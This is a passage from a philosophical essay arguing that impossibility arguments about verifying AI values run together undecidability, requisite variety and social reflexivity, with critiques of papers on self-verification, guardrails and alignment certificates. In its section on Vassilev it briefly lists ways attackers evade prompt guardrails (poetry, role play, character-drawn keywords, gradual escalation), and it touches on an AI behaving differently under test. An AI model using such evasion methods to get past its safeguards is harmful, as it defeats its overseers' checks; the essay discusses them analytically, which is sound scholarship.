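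In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) accepts the theorem but rejects this reading. He measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list of all programs, rather than by its length, and shows that the limit c depends heavily on the numbering. Some numberings reduce the limit to zero for a theory as strong as ZFC, and therefore for all weaker theories, while others raise it as high as we like. For example, program 1 could print the theory's axioms, the next billion programs could obviously do nothing, and the program immediately after those could print "1". The theory can then prove that "1" has a complexity above a billion, although its own axioms have a complexity of 1.

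Raatikainen admits that these numberings are artificial, but he also has an objection that applies to every numbering. The exact limit is set by the first program on the list that runs forever without the theory being able to prove that it does. Adding an axiom that this program never stops raises the limit, but the theory can hardly prove any more mathematics. By adding enough of these axioms to a very weak arithmetic, Raatikainen gets a theory that still proves almost no ordinary mathematics but has a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all of it.

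He also thinks that Chaitin's comparison confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity the sentence describes. "K(w) > 1,000,000" can be a short sentence if w has a short name. If we compare axioms and theorems as sentences, the claim is false, because the one axiom "everything equals itself" implies n = n for every number n, however complicated n is. The logician Torkel Franzén made much the same objection in his 2005 book on the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a newer strategy for defending Chaitin, based on later extensions of his theorem.

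These objections still leave a narrower link between axioms and information. In a fixed programming language, a theory with n bits of axioms can't prove that any specific string has a complexity above n plus a constant. But this is only an upper bound on what the theory can prove, and it applies to one kind of statement. Raatikainen shows that Chaitin's method can't always find the exact limit, because doing so would solve the halting problem. So Chaitin's theorem belongs with the results on undecidability. Counting the strings shows that these unprovable statements are common, but it isn't what makes them unprovable.

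### Two devices that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert has a better candidate for a common core. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), he defines an inference device as anything we can set up in different ways that then gives a yes-or-no answer, such as a computer, a measuring instrument or a person. For a device to infer a quantity in his sense, each possible value must have a setup in which the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

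No device can infer its own answer, because we would have to be able to set it up to correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?", and both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if we can choose their setups independently. We can set up device A to answer whether B will answer yes, and B to answer whether A will answer no. If both are right, A answers yes exactly when B does, and B answers yes exactly when A answers no. A would then answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible, so at least one device must be wrong.

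These proofs don't require infinity, and they hold for devices of any speed under any laws of physics. Like Scriven's argument, they rely on swapping yes and no. This shared step connects undecidability with the prediction of people who can react, and it is probably the strongest evidence for premise 5.

Wolpert's theorem still gives the combined thesis only modest support. It rules out mutual inference, so an overseer can infer an AI's answers as long as the AI can't also infer the overseer's. The theorem doesn't depend on which of them has more states, so it can't be used to bring in Ashby's law. It also applies to inferring a quantity with a definite value, so it doesn't cover a standard that changes.

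### Observers inside the system

Cyberneticists have made a broader case for unity. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster proposed a second-order cybernetics, which studies observers as part of the systems they observe. Stuart Umpleby later argued that Soros's theory of reflexivity fits this approach, because people in a market both observe it and act in it. On this view, an overseer studying an AI and a society reacting to a forecast follow the same pattern, in which the observer and the system influence each other.

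The pattern is real, but a loop doesn't imply a limit. A thermostat is in a loop with the room it heats and works well. The pollster whose forecasts approach 0.5 is in a loop with the voters and uses their reactions to find the right forecast. To prove an impossibility result, we also need to know how the loop behaves, for instance that the reaction has no fixed point.

Wang and colleagues even treat self-observation as a way to improve control. Their second-order regulator examines the record of a first-order regulator and selects a new control law for it. For example, an AI agent could detect that it has repeated the same action many times and change its strategy. This creates no contradiction, because the second-order regulator selects the new control law after the old one has operated.

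### From programs to institutions

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, has the most ambitious current programme for unifying these ideas. *One Theorem Behind Gödel, Turing, Kleene, Tarski, and Löb* presents a two-part "master fixed-point theorem". The first part is that in any system with a certain ability to represent its own transformations, every transformation F has a fixed point. The second is that if a property depends only on behaviour, and some items have it while others lack it, no procedure within such a system can decide which items have it. The proof of the second part is essentially Yanofsky's proof of Rice's theorem, which uses a supposed decider to swap the roles of safe and unsafe programs. Spivack reports that a computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

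In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Spivack applies the theorem to AI, arguing that no AI powerful enough to run arbitrary programs can contain a procedure that correctly certifies every such property of itself. He adds that this doesn't make AI safety impossible, because external checks and proofs of limited properties are still possible.

But Spivack's contrast between internal and external checks doesn't come from the theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm wherever it runs, so moving the algorithm to another computer doesn't help. A proof about one system, though, can be checked inside that system. The heater controller could carry its own one-line proof and a small program to check it. Spivack also infers that an AI's report of its own alignment is no evidence of alignment. Such a report may be worthless, but the theorem doesn't show this, because evidence doesn't have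 to be an infallible test for every case.

*No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* extends the argument to courts, science and AI governance. Spivack claims that no single institution can rule on every claim in a sufficiently rich domain without ever endorsing a false one or missing a true one. This follows if two bridging premises hold: the institution works like an algorithm, and the domain includes claims about arbitrary programs. A court that had to decide whether any given program stops would fail. But real courts hear a finite number of cases, and it isn't clear that judges follow an algorithm. A computer check of the proof can't establish either premise.

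The diagonal argument doesn't support Spivack's conclusion that governance needs several institutions with different strengths, either. If every institution follows an algorithm and they combine their verdicts by a fixed rule, the whole arrangement is one algorithm, and the same theorem applies to it.

His argument for diversity rests on two separate results. One is that adding evaluators who all catch the same problems doesn't increase the number of problems caught. The other assumes that claims fall into k groups and that each role in an institution can deal with only one group, so covering all the groups takes at least k roles. Both results are sound, but they are about counting and sets, and are much closer to Ashby's work than to Gödel's. The programme closest to the combined thesis therefore uses a different kind of proof for each of its two main conclusions.

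Spivack goes further in *The Theorem Behind the Twist*, describing self-reference as an operation available at every level of the universe, including the physical, biological and cognitive. But each application of Lawvere's theorem requires showing that the system can represent the relevant maps. For Gödel's theorem, this means encoding statements about proofs as statements about numbers, which took Gödel considerable work. The essay gives no comparable encoding for organisms or organisations. In 2006, Lawvere complained about attempts to use Gödel's work to re-establish "belief as a substitute for science".

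### Can an AI be predicted by something simpler?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, try to avoid the quantifier problem altogether. They accept that the halting theorem leaves room for safety proofs about particular systems, just as it leaves room for reliable calculators. Their "self-prediction argument" is meant to show that even one particular highly intelligent system is beyond certain prediction. It has two premises:

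1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If an algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system will be safe, that system could run the algorithm on itself and so predict the results of those deliberations that affect its safety.

They conclude that no such algorithm exists. The second premise depends on the assumption that the algorithm must be simpler than the system, so the system could use it.

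Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have no proof of the first premise and rely on its intuitive appeal. The idea is that a choice depends on weighing reasons, and nothing can replace the weighing. A diagonal argument supports part of this. An agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts can't predict itself correctly. But an agent that does whatever it predicts is always right, so intelligence alone doesn't produce the contradiction.

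The premise is also much less plausible for the predictions that safety requires. A chess player may not know which move she will choose but can be certain that it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could correctly reply that their argument doesn't apply here, because the legality of her move doesn't depend on her deliberation. But then their argument doesn't rule out making safety independent of deliberation in the same way, as the float switch on the water tank does for preventing overflow.

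Their assumption that the predictor must be simpler is also open to question. They accept that someone with detailed knowledge of a person's brain might predict what that person will have for dinner, using far more computation than the person does. A predictor of an AI could likewise use far more computation than the AI does. They worry that such a predictor would be an intelligent system that needs checking too, but they don't show that every complex predictor has to be intelligent in that sense.

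They concede that the argument doesn't cover predictions that are only highly probable, since people often predict their own choices with confidence. They try to cast doubt on these predictions too with the good regulator theorem, which they take to require that a controller have the same structure as the AI. The theorem doesn't require this, and the regulator that always blocks is a counterexample. Even if it did, this would be a second argument with a different basis, so the essay doesn't show that the limits on self-prediction and regulation are the same limit.

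### How the proofs compare

Undecidability and the contrarian form of social reflexivity both use a map without a fixed point, but requisite variety and the gradual change of people's values don't. The table compares the limits the three results establish. For social reflexivity, it covers the case in which no public forecast can be correct.

| | Undecidability | Requisite variety | Social reflexivity |
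|---|---|---|---|
| Proof method | Diagonal argument, extended to other problems by reduction | Counting the outcomes in a table | Showing that the reaction to forecasts has no fixed point |
| Is self-reference needed? | The standard proof uses it; Yanofsky asks whether it is essential | No | The forecast must affect its own subject, but needn't mention itself |
| Is infinity needed? | Yes: for finitely many questions, some lookup table gives all the right answers | No | No: two possible actions are enough |
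| What removes the limit? | Restricting the programs and inputs, or allowing the answer "unknown" | Adding useful responses, or changing the table so that one response gives the same acceptable outcome for many disturbances | Keeping the forecast from those who would react to it, or a reaction that has a fixed point |

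## Does the combined argument change the meaning of its terms?

No single theorem implies all three results, so the combined argument may seem valid only because the results share some words. To test this, we can write the argument in everyday words, replace each important word with its exact meaning, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

### The argument in everyday words and in exact ones

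The six steps of the argument reduce to three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is impossible to verify how a computing system will behave.
2. It is impossible to control a system without a model that has as much variety as the system.
3. It is impossible to have a correct model of a system that reacts to the model.
4. An advanced AI system computes, has more variety than its overseers, and changes the society that judges it. Therefore, it is impossible to verify its values.

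This sounds convincing, but the meaning of its main words depends on which result we have in mind:

| | Undecidability | Requisite variety | Social reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A program (in Gödel's theorem, a formal theory) | A source of disturbances | A group of people who react to what they hear |
| Model | The function a program computes | A mapping from events to responses, which appears only in the good regulator theorem | A belief or forecast held by someone in the group |
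| Verification | Running one algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program | No meaning, because the regulator acts and doesn't check | Observing whether events match the forecast |
| Impossible | Every algorithm fails on at least one program | No choice of responses in a fixed table beats the bound | Every forecast leads to a result that differs from it |

With the exact senses written out, the argument becomes:

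1. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.
2. If no outcome appears twice in the same column of a fixed table, a regulator with fewer responses than there are disturbances can't get the same outcome for all of them. The simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from events to responses.
3. If every forecast leads to a result that differs from it, no published forecast is correct.
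4. Therefore, no proof or evidence can establish that this AI system will satisfy human values in every situation it could meet.

The premises about programs and regulators are now theorems, and the one about forecasts is true by definition, so they hold for any AI system. The conclusion does not follow from them alone, because it would then have to be true of every program, including the heater controller. If all people want from the controller is that the power never exceeds 100, we can prove from the last line of its code that they will get it.

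The everyday version fails at two steps, one of which is the step from control to models. It concludes that nobody can control a reacting society, because control requires a model and no correct model of such a society exists. But the first premise uses "model" to mean a mapping from situations to actions, and the second uses it to mean a forecast, which society can falsify by reacting to it. For example, traffic lights that stay green longer when the queue is long follow a mapping from queue length to green time. Drivers who learn about this may change their routes, and the lights may then work less well, but the drivers can't make the mapping false, because it doesn't predict anything.

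The other faulty step is the one that ends in "verify". Suppose we keep a single meaning of that word throughout:

- If it means deciding by one algorithm for all programs, the premise about computing systems is true. But the conclusion is then only that no algorithm can judge every possible AI. This is Rice's theorem again, and the premises about control and society add nothing to it.
- If it means proving something about one system, the premise is false, as the heater controller shows.
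- If it means gathering evidence, the premise has no support from computability theory, because engineers can test a program whether or not anyone can decide its properties in general.

So no single meaning both makes the premise true and gives the conclusion that the argument's defenders want. The argument in this form does equivocate.

### Premises that would repair it

A defender can repair the argument by adding bridging premises. These four would be enough:

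- Nobody can prove that one AI system satisfies human values without a method that decides the question for every program.
- Nobody can verify a system without regulating it, in a table where no outcome appears twice in the same column.
- To verify an AI's values is to publish a correct forecast of what people will want after the AI has affected them, and their reaction has no fixed point.
- Evidence that falls short of certainty doesn't count as verification.

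Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues in effect assume the premise about proofs, without defending it, when they extend their theorem from agents that simulate Turing machines to any language model agent. Yampolskiy defends a weaker claim, that the first general AI will probably come from developers who ignored safety. The premise about proofs is false as a general claim, again because of the heater controller. A much more plausible claim is that nobody will soon find a proof about the values of a large neural network, but this is a prediction about research, and Rice's theorem gives it little support.

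People on discussion forums have defended the premise about regulation by arguing that a safety check must be as complex as the AI. The float switch on the water tank is a counterexample, because it has only two states however many the AI has. The premise is more plausible when an overseer has to repair damage after it happens and each kind of damage needs its own repair.

Großmann, and also Kanwal and Tran, defend part of the premise about forecasts, namely that AI systems can change the preferences by which people judge them. They don't claim that the reaction has no fixed point, and there is little reason to expect that it generally lacks one. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat changing values as something to manage. They suggest that humanity might take control of how its values develop, which would leave more room for people and AI to agree. They also want people to stay involved in an AI's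 decisions, because its goals could otherwise drift away from "our ever-changing preferences".

Yampolskiy defends the demand for certainty by appealing to the risk of extinction. But if verification requires certainty, the argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, Ashby's law or social reflexivity. Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out perfect guarantees partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. That reason applies to bridges too, so by this standard no engineer has ever verified one. Anyone who accepts that consequence can already conclude that AI values can't be verified.

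### Earlier misuses of Gödel's theorem

Critics have found the same mistake in other fields. The French writer Régis Debray claimed that every organised system needs closure and that no system can achieve this using only its own elements. He called this an extension of Gödel's theorem and inferred from it that government of the people by the people is logically contradictory. In *Fashionable Nonsense*, Sokal and Bricmont reply that Debray is wrong if he is applying the theorem directly. If he means it as an analogy, they say, it could be "suggestive but certainly not demonstrative", and he would still need arguments about people and how they behave. They add that his reasoning would work equally well as a proof of God's existence, which he denies.

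Sokal and Bricmont also object that using mathematics makes a claim about society seem eternal. Gödel's theorem will still be true in a million years, but nobody knows what societies will be like then. The same objection applies to the word "impossible" in the premise about forecasts. A correct public forecast may be impossible this year if voters stay at home when their candidate seems certain to win, but next year they may vote anyway.

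In a later lecture, Debray described his use of the theorem as "simply metaphorical or isomorphic". A metaphor requires only some resemblance, whereas isomorphic structures match exactly, part for part and relation for relation. Theorems carry over between isomorphic structures, but not between things that are only metaphorically alike.

Torkel Franzén's 2005 book examines many such cases. Its chapter *Incompleteness Everywhere* points out that "consistent", "complete" and "system" have technical senses in logic and other senses in ordinary language. In a review of the book, the philosopher Zach gives the claim that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete as an example of misuse. The incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to the Bible because the Bible isn't a formal system of arithmetic.

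The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued that physics can never be complete, because any physical theory will contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Franzén replied that the theorem guarantees only that the theory's arithmetic is incomplete, so the theory could still describe the physical world completely. Likewise, engineers who prove things about an AI system use an incomplete theory, but the statements the theory can't settle may have nothing to do with that system.

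Zach thinks Franzén sometimes dismisses respectable philosophical arguments too quickly. In his view, philosophers can apply Gödel's theorem usefully once they make their question precise, for instance by specifying what counts as a physical statement.

People can equivocate in good faith. Koskensilta (2012), in *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book*, quotes Franzén's remark that many non-mathematical ideas about Gödel's theorem "occur naturally to many people with very different backgrounds". Koskensilta adds that such misconceptions affect the thinking of students, mathematicians and even some professional philosophers of mathematics.

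### Gödel's theorem and forbidden prompts

The meaning of a term can also change within a single proof. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) asks whether an organisation can build guardrails (rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts) that always stop its AI system from giving out forbidden information. He states a theorem that for any checker there is a truth it can't verify. His example of such a truth is that x is an adversarial prompt, meaning a prompt the organisation's policy forbids. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

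But his proof concerns a different truth, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n." This is a statement about the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and the proof is essentially Chaitin's. It shows that when n is large, the checker can't prove of any forbidden prompt that its complexity exceeds n, which doesn't mean the checker will fail to recognise a forbidden prompt.

Suppose a policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "bomb". A filter that searches for the word enforces this policy perfectly. It will block a prompt of two million random bits followed by "bomb" without calculating the length of the shortest program that prints that prompt.

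The proof assumes that an algorithm can recognise forbidden prompts, because its search program goes through them in order of length. Vassilev could avoid this assumption by having the program search all strings instead, but then the proof would no longer be about forbidden prompts.

Vassilev also states a version of the theorem for real AI systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. He considers a case in which short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, so the statement about complexity is false for every one of them. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem is supposed to supply a truth that the checker can't verify, and a checker that rejects a falsehood is working correctly. This version also can't hold for every checker, because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and a large enough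 lookup table could contain every true statement of this kind about them. Vassilev rightly points out that nobody could test every prompt, and nobody could build such a table in practice either.

His main bridging premise, which he states openly, is that truth and its verification can be treated as strings and algorithms because AI systems work by computation. That is reasonable for guardrails that are themselves programs, but whether a policy forbids a prompt is still not a question about the prompt's complexity.

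The result about agents that run any code they find would come closer to supporting his claim that some prompts will evade *any* policy, because no filter for such an agent can block every harmful prompt without also blocking some harmless ones. But the claim is still too strong, because a filter that passes only the prompts it can prove harmless would block every harmful one.

The paper's practical case is better than its theorem. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, an academic discussion or attack instructions. Attackers can disguise a request as poetry or role play, draw its key word with text characters, or work up to it gradually over a conversation. He also cites findings by Zou and colleagues that prompt attacks on AI agents based on language models succeed almost every time. This is evidence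 that present guardrails are weak, and it doesn't depend on Chaitin's work. Neither does his sensible advice to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them.

Vassilev's broader claim, that there are truths an AI system will never be able to prove, doesn't depend on a change of meaning. The claim is correct for an idealised system with unlimited memory and time, as long as an algorithm produces the system's proofs and all of them are sound.

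### Incompleteness and chaos

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some systems that follow exact rules. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size ε, which then grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays within a tolerance δ until about

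T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε),

where C is a constant. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 2.3/λ. If λ is 1 per day, that is a little over two days.

Ganguly calls incompleteness and chaos independent limits and claims no new theorem about either. The new claim, which combines the two, is that an agent can't compute how far ahead it can predict accurately in arbitrary chaotic environments. Ganguly sketches a proof. The agent would have to check its prediction errors for every starting state and every length of time. Ganguly connects this task to the halting problem but doesn't give the reduction that a full proof would need.

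The claim may be true if the environment can be any program. But an agent can sometimes compute its limit for a particular chaotic environment. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Errors double at each step (if we count 0 and 1 as the same point). An agent that knows the starting number to within 2^−50 and tolerates an error of 2^−10 can work out that its forecast will be good for 40 steps.

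Ganguly also infers from Gödel's second theorem that the agent isn't guaranteed to be able to verify that its errors stay small at all times. That is true, but it doesn't make such verification impossible. A theory that can't prove its own consistency can still prove many statements about all times, including that the errors in this example double at every step.

The paper states its main result carefully, saying that the agent can't verify its limit "universally". But its conclusion suggests that the result may help explain why long reasoning and self-verification "inevitably degrade", even in very capable systems. This doesn't follow, because showing that no agent succeeds in every environment doesn't show that every agent gets worse. Ganguly does describe the remarks about language models as "illustrative rather than empirical", so they aren't meant as evidence.

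Ganguly cites Vassilev for the suggestion that absolute safety guarantees may be unattainable for advanced autonomous agents. This claim is much broader than Vassilev's proof, which is about the complexity of forbidden prompts.

### Distinctions that supporters draw

Writers who favour impossibility arguments also warn against running them together. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five kinds by the mechanism behind them:

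- Deduction: there are limits to what anyone can prove or compute with certainty.
- Indistinguishability: different inner states or structures produce the same data.
- Induction: limited experience fits many different hypotheses.
- Tradeoffs: no option is best in every respect, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system has all of a certain set of desirable properties.
- Intractability: an answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory.

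These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of limit may not work for another. For example, more data can help researchers choose between hypotheses, but no amount can distinguish two structures that always produce the same data.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also list the law of requisite variety as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed". They list Yampolskiy's own claim that AI decisions are unexplainable as unproven, partly because it treats an explanation as a proof. The same kind of objection applies to the combined argument.

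The word "system" is defined less carefully, as any non-empty part of the universe. A computer, a thermostat and a country are all systems in this sense, so results about very different things seem to be about the same thing. Turing's and Gödel's theorems are about abstract programs and formal theories, which don't obviously count as systems under this definition.

In a forum post arguing that general AI is impossible to control, the writer asks people to settle what they mean by "control", "general AI" and "stay safe" before they argue, so that they don't switch between meanings. For example, a machine that aims not to kill everyone may still do so through side effects that nobody monitors. The writer defines general AI as machinery that can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. A conclusion about such machinery wouldn't automatically apply to a chatbot that depends on a company's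 staff and power supply.

### What an analogy can establish

Defenders can reply that comparisons between fields are legitimate and often fruitful, even when the words don't mean exactly the same thing. Rogers and Molzon argue that if the analogy between legal systems and axiomatic systems is "tight enough", some results about number theory may usefully carry over to law. Legal theorists would then have to become comfortable with incompleteness, as mathematicians have.

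Their condition is the right one. The reduction used to prove Rice's theorem meets it, because each translated question has the same answer as the original. The entropy version of Ashby's law is also a tight analogy, because the same equations describe regulation and communication.

A looser analogy can still suggest what to investigate. Someone who compares an AI under test with voters who have read a forecast may wonder whether the AI behaves differently when it detects the test, though only experiments can answer that. A loose analogy can also suggest the wrong cause. For example, a tax code that doesn't mention a new kind of asset is incomplete in the ordinary sense, but not for any reason related to Gödel's theorems, and legislators can fill the gap by adding a provision.

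One kind of tight analogy between undecidability and requisite variety is provably impossible. Suppose an algorithm could translate every question about whether a program stops into a finite table like Ashby's, where the regulator can get the same outcome in every row if and only if the program stops. We could then solve the halting problem by trying each of the regulator's finitely many choices. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so the translation can't exist. A defender could instead use an infinite table that a program generates row by row. Whether the regulator can get the same outcome in every row can then be undecidable, but the undecidability comes from the program and remains however many responses the regulator has.

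## Can the three limits be combined without that mistake?

A defender can give up the claim that the three results are one limit and treat them as separate obstacles. Suppose people want lasting assurance about an AI system, meaning good grounds to believe that it will go on doing what they want for as long as they use it. They then need:

- a design whose behaviour they can check against a written requirement,
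- enough useful responses to whatever goes wrong while the system is running,
- a requirement that they will still accept after the system has changed how they live.

Undecidability makes the first requirement harder to meet, requisite variety the second, and social reflexivity the third. The argument is only that assurance fails if any of the three is unmet. This involves no equivocation, because no word has to keep the same meaning from one premise to the next.

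### When separate obstacles add up

A single insurmountable obstacle makes assurance impossible, however easy the others are, but it must be insurmountable for the particular system and standard of success being considered. Suppose a critic shows that no algorithm can check every program, that one factory's supervisor has too few responses, and that no public forecast of one election can be correct. All three claims could be true even if assurance were possible for every AI system. Similarly, an obstacle to certainty doesn't rule out assurance when a developer has promised only that failures will be rare.

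If the obstacles are difficult but not insurmountable, the conclusion is a judgement of likelihood. Suppose developers have a 0.8 chance of overcoming each of three obstacles, and the chances are independent. They overcome all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't make success impossible. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4, if no two failures occur together, to 0.8, if all three always occur together. None of the theorems establishes whether the chance of overcoming each obstacle is 0.8, 0.1 or 0.99.

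People may be able to overcome each of several obstacles separately but not all of them together. For example, a student may be able to pass either of two exams but not both, because they take place at the same hour. So the combined argument depends heavily on whether the remedy for one limit interferes with the remedy for another.

### Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* comes closest to this form of the argument. A clear target doesn't guarantee that anyone can build or verify a system that meets it, and a system that meets it may still have bad effects on society.

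Choosing the target is hard partly because people's values conflict, and partly because a target defined by consequences requires knowledge that nobody has yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar one. He concedes that his complexity results on verification are worst-case, but replies that a general guarantee must hold in the worst case too. That is true, but it doesn't apply to a developer who wants a guarantee for one restricted system.

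The evidence about society is more varied. In a 2018 study of predictive policing, Ensign and colleagues showed that when software sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, which can make the software send still more police. Shen and colleagues (2026) built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles of the AI company Anthropic. These organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of the studies of interacting agents establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies show that safety training may not carry over from one agent to a group, but they don't show that perfect alignment would not be enough.

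A simple example proves the point about groups more clearly. The AI-controlled pump described earlier can't make its 100-litre tank overflow, because it adds at most 5 litres a minute and a float switch stops it at 90. But the switch acts only at the start of each minute, so three such pumps filling one tank can take it from 89 litres to 104, making it overflow even though each pump still meets its own requirement.

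We can repair this by setting the switches to 85 litres, since three pumps can't then take the tank past 100. So success with one pump neither guarantees nor prevents success with three. Großmann declares alignment "not solvable" in his abstract, even for a concrete target, but in the main text he claims only that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. His evidence supports only the weaker claim, which also fits his advice to keep monitoring the effects of AI on society instead of relying on a single certificate.

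### Two barriers with one conclusion

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tries to prove that two separate barriers stand in the way of verification itself. The paper defines three properties that a verifier might have:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one. (A forum post about the result calls this generality.)
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

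The "semantic barrier" is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. This rests on the hardness and undecidability results reported earlier, though Agarwal notes that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. It can test only finitely many inputs, and some aligned system and some misaligned one will behave identically on all of them. Agarwal infers a trilemma from the two barriers, in which a verifier can have any two of the properties but not all three.

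Both theorems amount to the claim that no verifier is sound, complete and tractable, so either one alone would give us the trilemma. The second could add a different reason for it, but that reason holds only for verifiers that learn about a system by testing it, whereas Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters.

In the paper's running example, a system consists of one number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable. A verifier that can only run tests needs just one. It can try the input 0.05 and certify the system if the output is 1, which is wrong only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier with n tests must wrongly reject the aligned systems in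 an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but the proof chooses the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests, so the verifier has to choose them without knowing the standard.

Another, more general reason the second theorem can't cover verifiers that read the network is that it would then imply P ≠ NP, an open problem that Agarwal's proof doesn't settle. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could give the right verdict on every ReLU network for the kind of requirement that Katz and colleagues studied, so a proof that no such algorithm exists would also prove P ≠ NP.

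Agarwal also tests a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output should be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that bounds the output for a whole box of inputs at once, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for larger ones. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the method failed because its bounds are crude, and the requirement could be checked exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so it would be enough to check the output at the corners of each region's part of the square. The network was also right at only 95% of the grid points Agarwal used to measure its accuracy, so it may break the requirement, in which case a sound verifier should not certify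 it.

The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP and the networks can be large, but it depends on the semantic barrier. It applies to verifiers that must handle every system in a class.

The forum post's writer also claims that an agent with limited resources can't list every situation it may face if the consequences of its actions can depend on arbitrary computation. The writer says that neither this result nor Agarwal's subsumes the other. If so, that is a reason to count them as different obstacles, but it doesn't make either insurmountable, because a system can be safe in situations nobody has listed. For example, the heater controller keeps its power within the limit at temperatures its designers never thought of.

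### Pillars that share a foundation

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five "pillars of impossibility" and calls each of them sufficient on its own:

- Geometric: safe networks have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible networks, so training can't find them.
- Computational: checking safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables.
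- Statistical: to learn about a disaster that happens once in a million cases, an AI needs more than a million examples.
- Information-theoretic: the safety rules of the real world don't fit into any feasible network.
- Dynamic: training for capability works against safety.

The proof of the geometric pillar fails. Yao argues that if a network's safety margin meets a fixed minimum, a small change to the network can always push the margin below that minimum. But Yao also holds that the margin varies continuously with the network's parameters. If the minimum is 1 and a network has a margin of 2, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 1, so the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. That standard is looser than the theorem's, but the result is poor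 support for the claim that there are no safe policies to find.

The computational limit holds only for very strict standards. The proof uses inputs of m bits and a tolerated error rate below 2^−m, which rules out even one wrong answer among all possible inputs. Yao says a practical tolerance of 10^−9 falls within this range, but it doesn't for inputs of 30 bits or more, because 2^−30 is already smaller than 10^−9. For shorter inputs, a computer can try every case, since there are at most about 537 million. About 4.6 billion random tests can distinguish a perfect system from one that fails more than once in a billion cases with 99% confidence, provided the tests resemble actual use and reveal every failure.

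That error rate may still be too high. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. A stricter standard needs more tests, but the number of tests grows in proportion to the strictness rather than exponentially, as in the theorem.

Some of the other pillars depend on the first. One of the statistical theorems, that no finite set of data can lead a learner to a safe policy, assumes that safe policies have measure zero. A theorem in the dynamic pillar, that even many training runs will miss the safe policies, assumes that these policies form a set of lower dimension than the whole space. Yao's proof sketch for the claim that safety rules don't fit into a network doesn't estimate how much information the rules contain or how much the network can hold. The abstract calls the five proofs "independent", but the closing synthesis calls them "not independent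 difficulties". The second description is more accurate, so if one argument fails, it weakens several others.

Yao thinks all five confirm an "Enumeration Paradox". The paradox is that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but they could supply complete examples of the rules only if they had already written them down. This confuses stating a rule with recognising cases of it. Most people can label photographs of their friends without being able to state the rules for recognising a face. The paradox does show that a finite set of examples leaves some cases open, and these cases matter more as the safety standard gets stricter.

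### Ambiguous instructions and physical limits

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, combines two claimed limits with a proposed way around them.

The computational limit comes from Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), which covers the problem of deciding whether a set of instructions has a consistent reading. Each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. For example, "helpful" may mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" may mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes, and "privacy" may mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Doing what users ask is incompatible with not recording conversations, and correcting mistakes requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy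 both constraints. With n terms there are 2^n combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any satisfies every constraint is NP-complete.

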